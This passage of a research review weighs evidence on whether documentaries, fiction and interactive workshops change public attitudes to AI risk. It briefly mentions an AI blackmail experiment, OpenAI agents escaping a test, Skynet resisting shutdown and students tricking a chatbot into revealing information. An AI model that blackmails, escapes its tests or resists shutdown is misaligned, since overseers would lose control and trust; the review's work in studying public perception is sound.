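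The Harvard event is a useful comparison for films mainly because it included the counterarguments. Estimates still rose on average, although Soares was there to answer each objection, which people criticised in a documentary can seldom do.

### The nearest thing to a trial

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) came close to running a proper test, although they used text and were studying whether people think differently about AI when a writer describes it as if it were human. They randomly gave American participants one of several packets of seven or eight pages, and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Most of the packets were neutral explanations of chatbots or of recommendation systems, such as the ones that suggest films. Describing the AI in human terms made little or no difference.

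They also included a "Doomsday" packet to check that their questions could detect any change. It contained extracts from an overview of catastrophic risks by the Center for AI Safety, a New York Times article about the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of its blackmail experiment. Afterwards, the 97 people who read it judged AI's effect on society less favourably and had less faith in safety testing.

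The first of these changes is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the study does not show how much of it the packet caused. Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday readers with their own earlier answers, not with the people who read neutral packets. They have published the anonymised answers, so others could make that comparison. The change in faith in safety testing is less certain because the researchers asked different questions before and after the reading and did not vary which set came first.

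This also makes one puzzling result hard to interpret. The packet was largely about losing control of AI, yet the evidence on whether readers became more worried about that was inconclusive. Before reading, people said whether they agreed with fairly mild statements, such as that AI can influence people's opinions. Afterwards they were asked about stronger ones, such as that people might become unable to turn an advanced system off. A reader could easily have become more worried and still agreed less with the second set than with the first.

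The Doomsday readers hardly changed their views on whether AI would replace doctors, teachers and other experts. This is slightly encouraging, because people who just wanted to sound alarmed would probably have given gloomier answers on jobs too.

The study also offers a little evidence about knowledge, which the Observatory, Wilson, and Kestin and Soares did not test. Of the first 100 people who received the Doomsday packet, 97 correctly answered at least seven of nine multiple-choice questions about it. One question asked what kind of experiment had produced the blackmail. The right answer was an artificial simulation, a fact that viewers of *The AI Doc* were likely to miss. But people answered three questions immediately after each article, and they knew a researcher was paying them to read it. Nobody had asked them the same questions beforehand, so some may already have known the answers.

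### What happens when the other side gets a hearing?

Most of the material in these studies argued for one side. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleague Nathan Young wrote up several arguments for AI risk and then ran what Grace calls "a casual little survey" of Americans, described in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (Grace, 2024). PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly* appears to cover the same survey, but AI software wrote that summary, so its figures need some caution.

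According to that summary, about 570 people took part. When they saw counterarguments next to the arguments, more of them lowered their estimate of the risk than raised it. Without counterarguments, estimates rose by an average of 1.3% (presumably percentage points). The results also depended on whether people typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button.

If this holds for video, a film that presents critics' arguments fairly may leave viewers' average risk estimate unchanged or even lower it. A campaigner would count that as a failure, but a teacher might not, because viewers could have understood both sides and found the critics more convincing. The makers of *The AI Doc* say they presented a strong case for each camp, so the film could affect risk estimates less than a five-minute news clip does.

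Six months after the film reached American cinemas, there appears to be no published study of its audience. Engadget's reviewer thought it was meant for people who occasionally use a chatbot but don't know why the technology is controversial. If those are the people who saw it, the Harvard figures suggest they would be easier to influence than people who follow the subject. But people who buy a cinema ticket for a documentary about AI may already follow the subject.

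The cost of a trial does not explain the gap. Hou and colleagues paid each participant $16.50 for a task they expected to take an hour. At that rate, a trial with 500 people, enough to detect a difference of about 5 points, would cost $8,250 plus the recruitment website's fee. That is a small fraction of what the AI 2027 video cost.

### Does video beat text?

In the Observatory's first study, videos raised people's estimates more than articles did. The difference was 4.8%, apparently also in percentage points, and according to the report, chance would produce such a result less than 1% of the time.

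That calculation treats the 500 participants as the sample. For a claim about videos in general, the number of videos matters more, and at most a handful of the ten items were videos. In a group that small, one outstanding item can account for much of the advantage, and a CNN video featuring the physicist Stephen Hawking did especially well. Some readers attributed its success to Hawking's reputation. Another pointed out that most of the clip was an interview with the documentary maker James Barrat, who speaks very well, and that a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had not stood out. The speaker, the script or the medium could explain the video's success, and the study cannot show which did.

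In the second study, one video and one article at least came from the same outlet, Fox News. The video raised risk estimates by about 8 points and the article by about 4, but the article raised concern slightly more. They had about the same effect on people's lists. With 50 people in each group, these results don't show that either format is better.

Differences in length also make the pieces harder to compare. The Observatory combined its two studies and found that longer articles tended to change more people's views, with a weaker pattern for videos. In Wilson's pilot, the story that produced the largest reported changes also took the longest to read. A longer piece has room for more arguments and examples, but the longer pieces in these studies also differed from the shorter ones in subject and author. The Washington Post article was about as long as one from Salon but changed far fewer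 people's views.

Experiments on other subjects have dealt with this by giving people the same content in different forms. In *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues ran two large randomised experiments with political messages, including some about American politics. People who watched a video were more likely to believe the event in it had happened than people who read about it, but video was only slightly better at changing attitudes or intentions.

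*The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations* reports a similar result on foreign policy. The researchers expected an AI-generated video to have the strongest effect on people's feelings and policy preferences. The video did no better than a long plain text and marginally worse than a text with pictures. All three did better than a short text on nearly every measure, which suggests the amount of detail mattered more than the medium.

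Neither experiment was about AI risk, and a synthetic video may be duller than a good presenter. But they are better evidence on this question than the Observatory's comparison, because the groups in each experiment received much the same information. Watching a video about AI risk probably changes attitudes slightly more than reading a transcript does. The larger advantage of video is probably that many people who would watch for half an hour would never read 20 pages on the same subject.

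The finding about belief in events suggests that footage could help convince people that a real incident happened, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents. Footage can't support a forecast in the same way, because there is nothing to film. But viewers who have just watched real news clips may extend some of their trust in them to a scene of what might happen in 2027, which gives film makers another reason to label clearly which scenes are real and which are speculative.

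### How large an effect is credible?

The three average increases are similar: 6.8 points in the Observatory's first study, about 7.6 in its second and 6.4 at Harvard. This similarity means less than it appears to, because demand effects may have raised all three and the groups started at very different levels. The rise from 13.5% to 20.3% in the Observatory's first study is an increase of half, while the rise from 50.5% to 56.9% at Harvard is an increase of about an eighth.

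These figures are best treated as upper limits. The 1.3 points from the AI Impacts survey are a possible lower figure for one-sided arguments, though that survey used text and the source for the number is weak. A short, one-sided video could plausibly raise paid viewers' average risk estimate by 2 to 6 points immediately after they watch it. That range is a judgement, and a single good trial could overturn it. The rise would probably be larger among people who know little about the subject, and close to zero among those who know it well or when critics get equal time. Concern might rise by up to a point on a scale from 0 to 10.

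An effect of that size would convince few sceptics. Six in ten people at Harvard chose the same range before and after an hour with one of the most committed advocates of the view that AI will kill everyone. If an organiser reports a rise of 20 points or more from one screening, the way they measured it is more likely to explain the rise than the film is.

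## Does fiction about AI change attitudes?

Fiction about AI can give people a clearer picture of a technology, but experiments have found little effect on how much they support it. Researchers have tested a full-length film about a helpful robot, still pictures of menacing machines and the phrase "killer robots". As of 2026, nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of a film in which AI is dangerous, so the evidence on films such as *Writing Doom* and *Slaughterbots* is indirect.

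### Getting lost in a story

Psychologists call becoming absorbed in a story "narrative transportation". A transported viewer pictures the scenes, feels for the characters and loses awareness of their surroundings. Appel, Krause and colleagues measured it in *Meaning Through Fiction* by asking people how much they agreed with statements such as "The narrative affected me emotionally".

Being absorbed in a story is supposed to make it more persuasive, because arguing back takes attention. Absorbed viewers should therefore raise fewer objections, such as whether a machine could really do what the story shows, and accept more of what it takes for granted. Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, cite earlier research in which people who were more immersed in a story were more likely to form beliefs that matched it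 and thought better of its main character.

If this is right, a gripping film about a machine that turns on its makers should worry viewers more than a dull film with the same plot, however good or bad the reasoning is. A film with a lovable machine should make viewers less worried. *Writing Doom* is unusual because its characters raise the objections themselves, so viewers can hear them answered while still absorbed in the story.

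Viewers may treat science fiction as separate from the real world. Appel and colleagues describe an experiment in which people used information from a fantastical story to answer questions about the real world, but less often than information from a story with an ordinary setting. A film set next year may therefore affect beliefs more than one set in the distant future. Its mistakes may also have more effect, since people pick up false information from stories too.

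### A thief and his robot

Appel and colleagues randomly assigned students to watch one of two full-length films. In *Robot and Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia becomes friends with his care robot. In the comparison film, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, journalists interview a man who says he has invented a time machine. The analysis covered 56 people, 41 of them women, with an average age of 21. The participants found the two films equally absorbing.

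Viewers of *Robot and Frank* said they had a much clearer idea of what a humanoid care robot could do. The difference was large, at 1.0 point on a five-point scale straight after the film and 0.97 points about two weeks later. But the scale measured self-rated understanding. For example, people only had to say whether they could name several chores for such a robot, and they had just spent an hour and a half watching one do chores.

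The film did not detectably make them more willing to use a robot. The difference was 0.16 points immediately after the film and 0.12 points two weeks later, and the true effect could plausibly range from a fall of a third of a point to a rise of two thirds of a point. A trial of this size could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 points or more.

Appel and colleagues instead emphasise an indirect effect of 0.30 points on willingness to use such a robot, which they calculate by multiplying three estimates (1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79). The film raised clarity by 1.00 point. Each extra point of clarity went with 0.38 points more agreement that such robots fitted the person's own values, and each point of that agreement went with 0.79 points more willingness to use one.

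Only the film's effect on clarity comes from random assignment. The other two links are correlations, and someone who already liked robots could easily say that the idea was clear, that it suited their values and that they would use one. The last two scales also measure nearly the same thing. One includes a statement about reluctance to imagine robots supporting elderly people, and the other a statement about imagining using one in old age. The trial is therefore good evidence that a film can clarify an idea, but poor evidence that people become more favourable as a result. Appel and colleagues suggest that understanding a technology better may put some people off it.

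Absorption made no detectable difference to these results, although 56 people are too few for a good test of the theory. In an earlier experiment by two of the same researchers, people who read about a robot in a story thought the robot less eerie than people who read about it in a leaflet. Both experiments were about making robots acceptable. Appel and colleagues expect that a film showing technology as a dangerous result of human pride could have a more negative effect, but they did not test one.

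### Two words and a list of films

Campaigners against autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of using science fiction to frighten people. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether this works on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, and summarise the results on the website Good Authority. They varied whether the questions used the phrase "killer robots". They also asked everyone which of a list of popular science fiction films and series they had seen, putting this question to half of the sample before the questions about weapons and to the other half afterwards.

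Neither the phrase nor the early reminder of the films had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Opposition was stronger when the list of films came first, but only among the keenest viewers.

People choose how much science fiction they watch, so the films may not be the cause of the greater opposition among keen viewers. But Young and Carpenter randomly chose who saw the list first, so the reminder probably caused the extra opposition that followed it. This result comes from one small group within the sample, though, and such results often fail to replicate.

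Young and Carpenter conclude that Americans mostly oppose autonomous weapons because of real fears about them. When people explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons. *Slaughterbots* may still have affected those who saw it, because it shows a weapon many had never imagined, while a list of titles only reminds people of old films.

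### The Terminator beside a warning

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested the effect of pictures. In March 2020 they gave 1,936 American adults a short definition of AI. Some people also read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, some that it could disrupt lives and "spell the end of humanity", some both statements and some neither. Alongside the text, people saw either no pictures or one of three sets: the virtual assistants Alexa and Siri, two friendly-looking household robots, or menacing AIs from films (a Terminator robot with the logo of Skynet, the system that controls it, and Ultron from the *Avengers* series).

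Everyone then said how much they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. Bingaman and colleagues combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4, with higher scores meaning more support for AI.

The pictures had no clear effect by themselves. Average support was 2.59 among people who read the hopeful text and 2.41 among those who read the warning, but neither differed detectably from the 2.50 among those who read only the definition. Text and pictures mattered somewhat more when they matched. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw Alexa and Siri with the hopeful text, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw the Terminator and Ultron with the warning.

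That gap of 0.48 points probably exaggerates the effect, because it compares the best and worst of 16 combinations. With about 120 people in each, chance alone would typically separate the highest average from the lowest by about 0.3 points. The overall statistical test suggests that matching had a small effect, accounting for about 1% of the variation in people's answers.

A picture in a survey is also a much weaker experience than a film, which can absorb its viewers. The experiment is more relevant to editors considering a picture of the Terminator at the top of an article, which probably has very little effect unless the article is also alarming.

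### People choose what they watch

Surveys can cover the films people have actually seen, over years rather than minutes. But viewing and attitudes can be correlated even if no film has changed anyone's mind.

Frequent viewers of science fiction can be more supportive of AI than other people even if the films have no effect, because people who love technology may be more likely both to watch them and to support AI. Suppose that 400 people in a town of 1,000 love technology, and that 70% of them often watch science fiction and 60% support AI. Among the other 600, 20% often watch it and 30% support AI. If watching has no effect, 204 of the 400 frequent viewers (51%) support AI, compared with 216 of the 600 people who watch less often (36%). A researcher who asked only about viewing and support would find this gap of 15 percentage points and might credit the films with it.

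Researchers can control for an interest in technology if they ask about it, but they can't ask about every factor that might matter. Attitudes may also affect what people watch, since people who already fear machines may enjoy films that show machines as dangerous.

Following the same people over time helps with this. About six months after the picture experiment, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues questioned 1,205 of its participants again for *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They checked whether support for AI had changed differently among people who watched more science fiction than among those who started with similar attitudes but watched less.

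On average, people who watched science fiction nearly every day moved only about 0.06 points more towards supporting AI than people who rarely or never watched it, and the true difference is unlikely to be above a quarter of a point. For technology news, the difference was 0.30 points, at a time when most news about AI was favourable.

The average may hide opposite effects in different groups. Watching science fiction was associated with higher support among people who also followed technology news, and with lower support among those who often talked about technology with family, friends or colleagues. Brewer and colleagues think news and conversation may affect whether people think of helpful or menacing fictional machines. That is plausible, but the survey did not record what people talked about. If it is true, discussing a film afterwards could affect attitudes as much as watching it.

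Nader and colleagues surveyed 1,222 Americans in the spring of 2020. Of these, 228 thought AI could take over the world, and 624 thought it could replace human jobs. People who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to think a takeover was possible.

People's beliefs were more closely related to whether they considered AI on screen realistic. Of those who did, 24% believed in a takeover, compared with 19% of those who considered it unrealistic, and their odds of believing in one were 1.3 times as high. Nader and colleagues report this link as statistically significant, but their analysis seems to include people with no view on realism. Among those who had a view, the 5-point gap could easily be due to chance.

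The link with optimism is clearer. Among people who were either optimistic or pessimistic about AI's future, 83% of those who found AI on screen realistic were optimistic, compared with 64% of those who did not. Those who found it realistic were also much more likely to say they could become fond of an AI. They may have been thinking of *Her*, in which a man falls in love with his computer's operating system, rather than *The Terminator*. Or people who are enthusiastic about AI may more readily believe that it can do what they see in films.

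### Rebellion after *The Hunger Games*

The best evidence that fiction can affect attitudes comes from a subject other than AI. In *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Jones and Paris (2018) report three experiments on dystopian fiction (stories set in oppressive future societies). One group read passages and watched clips from *The Hunger Games*, in which a teenager becomes the face of a revolt against a cruel government. In one experiment, another group got *Divergent*, which has a similar theme. The comparison group saw nothing before answering the questions.

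Jones and Paris then asked how far various actions are justified if people see a government as unjust. Participants answered on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). The table combines the three experiments and covers 550 people.

| Action | After *The Hunger Games* | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Civil disobedience | 73 | 74 |
| Damaging property | 34 | 28 |
| Cyber-attacks | 34 | 30 |
| Violent protest | 27 | 21 |
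| Armed rebellion | 27 | 20 |

The story made violence seem more acceptable but did not change views of peaceful disobedience. Jones and Paris used a statistical test that counts only changes in the direction they predicted, which makes it easier to call a result significant. The increases for violent protest and armed rebellion are also significant under the usual test, which counts changes in either direction, while the increase for cyber-attacks is borderline.

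*The Hunger Games* increased support for armed rebellion, which its makers presumably did not intend. The effects people usually expect from dystopian fiction, distrust of politicians and a feeling of powerlessness, did not appear. The average score for trust was 39 after *The Hunger Games* and 37 without it, and the one experiment that asked people whether they felt able to influence politics found no drop. Someone who had measured only trust would have concluded that the story was harmless and missed the increased support for rebellion.

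In the third experiment, according to Brewminate's *How dystopian narratives can incite real world radicalism*, one group read and watched news reports about real protests in Thailand, in which forces in riot gear used tear gas and water cannons. Approval of violent protest averaged 23 in this group, 30 after *The Hunger Games* and 25 in a comparison group that saw nothing. In this experiment alone, the 5-point rise from fiction could be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that fiction persuades where fact does not. Americans may also have felt less involved in events in Thailand than in the fate of a heroine they knew from the cinema.

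Nobody has tested whether fiction about AI has a similar side effect, though some of it also portrays violence as justified. In *Terminator 2*, the heroes blow up the laboratory of the company whose work will lead to Skynet. A viewer could conclude that AI may be dangerous, that attacking an AI company is justified, or both. As described earlier, industry figures blamed inflammatory language for a petrol bomb attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive. Jones and Paris's results don't settle whether they were right, because Jones and Paris measured opinions about an unjust government a few minutes after a story, and approval of violence remained low in every group. The results do give makers of AI dramas a reason to ask viewers whether they approve of violence, as well as how worried they are about AI.

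### Does the Terminator help people understand or help them laugh it off?

It is hard to explain loss of control to a beginner without mentioning *The Terminator*, and some researchers think this is useful. Obozintsev, in a thesis at the University of Delaware, suggests that killer robots from entertainment resonate with people and give them a foundation for understanding AI. Nader and colleagues describe how New York residents compared the robotic dogs that the city's police acquired in 2020 with the killer robot dogs in an episode of *Black Mirror*. City council members used the comparison to criticise the police, whose contract for the dogs ended in April 2021. The comparison let people explain in a few words what bothered them, though it may not have decided the matter.

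Other people think the images make the subject look like make-believe. *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice* quotes a focus group member who first came across AI in Arnold Schwarzenegger's films and took it for "a fantasy world". In interviews for *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI*, researchers who use AI in public health complained that journalists report on it as though it came from the films. In Nader and colleagues' survey, 49% called the AI in the *Terminator* films unrealistic and 35% called it realistic. For *Black Mirror*, 57% called it realistic, though respondents were divided over whether the series portrays AI positively, negatively or both.

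Research on another technology, genetics, suggests that people can find a film unrealistic without dismissing the risk it depicts. *Popular culture and genetics; friend, foe or something more complex?* describes studies in which people used films and other popular culture to think about genetics while remaining aware that they were fiction. Someone can similarly find a robot from the future absurd and still wonder what would happen if nobody could turn an AI system off.

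In the picture experiment, people who saw a warning together with a Terminator were the least supportive of AI of all 16 groups. This is rough evidence against the idea that the image makes a warning look silly, because the differences were small and Bingaman and colleagues asked about support for AI rather than belief in the danger.

Both sides may also overestimate how much people think about these films. When Brewer and colleagues asked 1,936 Americans for the first thing that came to mind about AI, "robot" was by far the most common answer, with 554 mentions. Only 11% mentioned science fiction, and only 35 people named the Terminator or Skynet. Those who mentioned science fiction were no less supportive of AI than others.

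A better objection to the Terminator is that it teaches the wrong picture of AI. A vivid image of one danger makes it easier to remember, but can lead people to forget others. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* warns that exaggerated fears and too much emphasis on human-like machines may contribute to a misinformed debate. An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* says that stories about superintelligence are easy to talk about, but that this doesn't show superintelligence is the greatest risk.

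The plot of *Terminator 2* is closer to the researchers' argument than the pictures that usually accompany articles about AI risk. Skynet attacks after people try to switch it off, so viewers who remember this know one reason why a system might resist. The usual picture is a metal skeleton with glowing red eyes, which suggests that a dangerous AI needs a body and hates people. The OpenAI agents that escaped their test in July 2026 had no bodies, and their behaviour can be explained without hatred.

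All the experiments and surveys on AI described here predate ChatGPT. Nader and colleagues point out that fiction matters most when people have no other source of information. Many people now use a chatbot at work or at home, and that experience may keep them from believing a film's mistakes. It may also make a film about a machine that talks, plans and deceives seem much less like fantasy than it did in 2020.

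## What happens in a participatory film workshop, and does taking part add to watching?

A participatory film workshop adds voting and discussion to a film. The survey of science fiction viewers found tentative signs that such conversation may affect attitudes, but nobody appears to have tested whether people learn more about AI, or change their minds more, in a workshop than by watching the same film straight through.

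### Two hours of *AI Basics*

The best-documented workshop is *AI Basics: Thrills or Chills?* by the London director Martin Percy, who has won a BAFTA and an Emmy for his interactive films. Innovate UK, the British government's innovation agency, funded it. The host shows four interactive films of about ten minutes each, and the group discusses each one before the next starts. The films total 42 minutes, according to The Inclusive AI Project, the initiative behind the workshop, so a two-hour session leaves more than an hour for voting and discussion.

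The Inclusive AI Project's *AI Basics*, a web page about the workshop, lists bias, copyright and human-level AI among the subjects. FEST's *AI Basics* (2025), an account of a session at a Portuguese film festival, mentions possible advances in medicine as well as unsettling visions of the future. The workshop covers much more than AI risk, and Percy has said he would like to make a version that focuses more on safety. One scene shows a conversation between a person and Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The facts in the film are numbered so that viewers can check them afterwards against a fact sheet on the project's website.

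The host begins by asking how important AI is. Participants can answer that it is as important as the Internet, the Industrial Revolution or the evolution of humans. The films include more questions, with pauses for replies. At the end, the host repeats the first question. At the festival, several participants told the group how AI had disrupted their work in film.

In *AI Basics*, an article for the E-Lab at King's College, Cambridge, Percy explains that he wanted an alternative to films in which the maker talks and everyone else listens. By the time he wrote it, he and his team had run dozens of sessions. At King's in November 2024, complete beginners sat next to leading experts on AI risk. A few days later he ran a session at a secondary school near Tilbury Docks, in a poorer area, where he found the conversation less lively but the pupils still engaged. Beginners at King's could ask experts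 questions, which the pupils presumably could not, so the two groups may have learned quite different things from the same film.

Some sessions are open to anyone who registers. PocketGamer.biz's *Sign up for AI Basics* (2026) advertised a free two-hour session on Zoom on a Thursday evening in January 2026, after Percy had spoken at a games industry event. People who attend such a session are probably more curious about AI than most.

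### From 10% to 40%

Percy reports these approximate averages for the question about importance:

| AI is as important as ... | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| the Internet | 20% | 0% |
| the Industrial Revolution | 70% | 60% |
| the evolution of humans | 10% | 40% |

These are the maker's own figures. He does not say how many people or sessions they cover, or whether a session with 8 people counts as much as one with 80. He had no comparison group and did not ask anyone again later.

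The totals also don't show how many people changed their answer. In a group of 100, 20 people could have moved from the Internet to human evolution and another 10 from the Industrial Revolution to human evolution, so that only 30 people changed their answer, most of them by two steps. Or 20 could have moved from the Internet to the Industrial Revolution and 30 others from the Industrial Revolution to human evolution, so that 50 people each moved one step. The number could even be 70 if, in addition, the 10 people who began at human evolution moved down to the Industrial Revolution and 10 more moved up from there to replace them.

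Percy could find out which of these happened by linking each person's first and last answers, as the researchers did at the Harvard event.

People leaving early can explain only part of the shift. If all 20 people who answered "the Internet" left, the share choosing human evolution would rise to just 12.5% of those who stayed. For departures alone to raise it to 40%, 75 of the 100 people would have to leave. Random changes of mind are also a poor explanation, because they would move answers in both directions. Many participants therefore probably gave a higher answer at the end than at the start.

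It is less clear what the higher answer means. A doctor who expects AI to cure most cancers and a philosopher who expects it to wipe out humanity can both say that it matters as much as human evolution. The question measures how important people think AI is, not how dangerous, and since it has no right answer, it cannot show that anyone understood AI better. Percy has still presented the shift as evidence that the workshop changes understanding. Being asked the same question again after two hours on how AI could transform the world may also make people feel that they should give a higher answer (a demand effect).

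### Why did the climate audiences not move?

Percy had earlier made a similar workshop, *Climate Emergency Interactive*. He found that people usually arrived with clear opinions about climate change and left with the same ones, though often with more energy and passion. In the AI sessions, he writes, "people often completely change their minds". He concludes that many people have not yet considered the main questions about AI and are still working out what they believe.

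The polls described earlier support this explanation, since more than 40% of people in several European countries had no clear view of AI's merits. So do the Harvard figures, in which people who knew little about the subject raised their estimates most. But Percy gives no numbers for the climate workshop, and the contrast could have other causes.

The results of the AI and climate workshops may differ because participants were asked different questions. People have heard and repeated opinions about climate change for decades, but hardly anyone has an opinion ready on whether AI matters as much as human evolution. An equally unfamiliar question about the climate might have produced changes too. The AI participants may also have had more room to raise their answers, since 90% of them started below the highest one, whereas people who sign up for a workshop on the "climate emergency" probably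 already think the problem is very serious. The AI films may also have told people more that was new to them.

The contrast counts slightly against the idea that participants changed their answers only to please the host. Both workshops had the same maker and a similar format, so politeness should have changed some answers about the climate too. However, people with firm opinions may be less willing to change their answers out of politeness.

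To test his explanation, Percy could ask participants at the start how sure they are of their answers. If he is right, those who are least sure should change most, whether the subject is AI or the climate. A workshop arguing that AI is overrated should also lower people's answers about as easily as his raises them. If it did, the shift would be less of an achievement for this particular workshop, and hosts would have more responsibility to present the subject fairly.

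### The 29% claim for Lifesaver

Percy's main evidence that interactive film works better than other methods comes from first aid. He directed Lifesaver, a free interactive film in which viewers try to save a person whose heart has stopped. They decide what to do, see the result and can go back after a mistake. They practise chest compressions by moving a phone or tablet up and down. Percy says Lifesaver produced 29% better outcomes than face-to-face training when researchers tested learners six months later. He has also said that his films improve cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) training by more than 100%.

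Both figures match results in *The school Lifesavers study* (Yeung, Kovic and colleagues, 2017), a trial with 81 pupils aged 12 and 13 in Birmingham. One class used Lifesaver, a class at a second school learned from an instructor, and a class at a third school did both. Assessors then watched the pupils try to revive a manikin. The table shows how many of the pupils who managed to perform CPR at all did it adequately, in the assessors' judgement.

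| When tested | Lifesaver only | Instructor only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after training | 4 of 16 (25%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 22 of 24 (92%) |
| After 3 months | 10 of 24 (42%) | 8 of 22 (36%) | 19 of 26 (73%) |
| After 6 months | 10 of 21 (48%) | 7 of 19 (37%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |

At six months, the success rate was 29% higher in the Lifesaver class than in the class with an instructor, but the classes would have been about level if two of the ten successful Lifesaver pupils had failed. With so few pupils, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 20 percentage points in the instructor's favour to 40 in Lifesaver's. The six-month test was also the most favourable to Lifesaver of the three tests. Straight after training, the Lifesaver class's success rate was 57% lower than that of the class with an instructor.

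Other measurements in the trial show no advantage for Lifesaver at six months. Pupils who had used it averaged 4.7 out of 10 for skills, compared with 4.4 for those taught by an instructor, and both groups pressed the manikin's chest down by an average of just under 33 millimetres. Yeung and colleagues concluded that the two methods were comparable on several important skills, a much more modest claim than Percy's.

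The figure of more than 100% is better supported, but it applies to Lifesaver combined with an instructor. After six months, the class that had both was more than twice as successful as the class that had only an instructor, and a gap that large is unlikely to come from chance differences between individual pupils. But the class that had both also had more training time, because its pupils did both sessions in full. Each method was also tried with only one class at one school, so a keener class or better teachers could explain part of any difference in the table.

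Yeung and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call the trial a proof of concept. Resuscitation Council (UK), which produced Lifesaver, funded the trial. One of the researchers helped create Lifesaver but took no part in the assessment or analysis. Attitudes also improved after training in all three classes, but it's unclear which class improved most because the published table is inconsistent about which scores belong to which class.

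In a larger trial at a Dutch music festival in 2019, researchers randomly assigned 381 adults to 20 minutes of CPR training with either an instructor or a virtual reality version of Lifesaver. *Long-term Effect of Face-to-Face vs Virtual Reality Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation (CPR) Training* (Nas, Thannhauser and colleagues, 2022) reports the answers of the 188 people who completed a survey six months later. Both groups typically got seven of nine knowledge questions right. But 81% of those taught by an instructor said they would start CPR on a stranger, compared with 71% of those who had used Lifesaver.

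That 10-point gap could be due to chance. The two groups' answers did differ significantly overall, mainly because seven people in the Lifesaver group, and nobody in the instructor's group, said they would not help. A larger share of those who replied in the instructor's group were health professionals (34%, compared with 19%), which could explain some of its greater willingness. Still, the result gives no reason to think an interactive film is better than a person at changing what people are willing to do.

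Both trials compared Lifesaver, an interactive film, with a human teacher rather than an ordinary film, so they cannot show whether interaction works better than passive viewing.

### Why chest compressions are a poor guide

Even a convincing result for Lifesaver would be weak evidence about attitudes to AI. CPR has a correct method, and a sensor in the manikin can measure in millimetres how well a learner follows it. Learners practise the task itself by moving a phone up and down, and the film corrects them if they get the rhythm wrong. Someone voting on the importance of AI isn't practising anything, and a film can't correct their answer.

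*Lifesaver* is a better model for an interactive film that teaches people about AI risk. For example, viewers could choose how many points the tea-making robot described earlier gets for making tea and for being stopped, watch it fight off its owner or press its own button, and try again. They would have to predict what the robot would do, and would find out immediately if they were wrong. The question that opens and closes *AI Basics* doesn't give viewers this feedback.

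### What voting in company can do

*Lights, camera, interaction!* (Gallon, 2021), a master's thesis at the University of York, describes a test of *Butterfly*, an interactive film about bullying. Viewers watch a girl called Lisa on one screen while the abusive messages she receives appear on their phones. Near the end, they vote on whether to see a revealing picture of her. If the majority votes yes, Lisa cuts off her hair because of the bullying. If the majority votes no, a teacher makes the bully delete the messages.

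Gallon showed *Butterfly* online in ten sessions and analysed the answers of 68 viewers, most of them people she knew. On scales from 10 to 50, their positive feelings fell by about 3 points and their negative feelings rose by 3 or 4. Gallon considers this a success because the story is sad. But a sad film would probably lower people's mood even without voting, and nobody saw *Butterfly* without the phone messages and the vote. She also did not follow up with viewers later.

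The film did less to make people think about their own situation. Viewers rated the statement that it had done so 3.25 out of 6 on average, and Gallon concludes that *Butterfly* will probably not have a transformative effect on most people. She blames this film more than the format, since 25 viewers wanted it to be longer or more complex. Another complaint was about the interactive part. Twenty-one viewers wanted a slower film, and one of them explained that reading the messages meant missing what was happening on the main screen. Older viewers also found the system harder to use, and two people over 40 gave up. Stopping the film for each vote, as *AI Basics* does, keeps viewers from missing the action but doesn't necessarily make the system easier for older people to use.

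Gallon's most useful recommendation for workshop hosts is to hide the votes. Viewers could see votes as they came in and change their own until voting closed, and she noticed people switching to the more popular choice. Seventeen viewers who thought interactive films were best watched alone gave social pressure or the influence of other people's opinions as a reason.

People who voted with the majority were about as likely to have hesitated as those who voted with the minority (41% and 45%), which weakens one piece of her evidence for conformity. She points out that 19 people in the majority had hesitated, compared with 10 in the minority, but the majority was more than twice as large.

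Conformity with the first vote is unlikely to explain Percy's results, because the answer that gained the most was the least popular one at the start. Participants could still have followed the host, an impressive speaker in the discussion or the first votes to appear in the final poll. But in Gallon's survey, 36 people thought interactive films worked well both alone and in a group, and several valued the chance to debate. If the host reveals the votes only after everyone has answered, people can decide for themselves and then debate the result.

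### A workshop that made AI seem less threatening

Evaluations of AI-literacy workshops, which teach people how AI works and how to use it sensibly, are a closer comparison than studies on first aid or bullying. *Beyond AI Hype* (Okolo, 2024) describes five three-hour sessions for school students in a rural part of New York State. The students trained a simple model on pictures or sounds they had collected, tried to trick a chatbot into revealing information, looked for cases of AI bias, and discussed who is responsible for using AI safely.

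Only four students took part. Before the workshop, they rated their understanding of AI at an average of 3 out of 5. Afterwards, Okolo asked whether their understanding had improved, and their agreement averaged 4.75 out of 5. The two questions are different, so the difference between the averages doesn't measure improvement. Okolo also reports a median of 4.5 for the second question, which is impossible for four whole-number answers averaging 4.75. The study had no knowledge test or comparison group. The conclusion that the workshop improved the students' knowledge may well be true after 15 hours of teaching, but these ratings are not good evidence for it.

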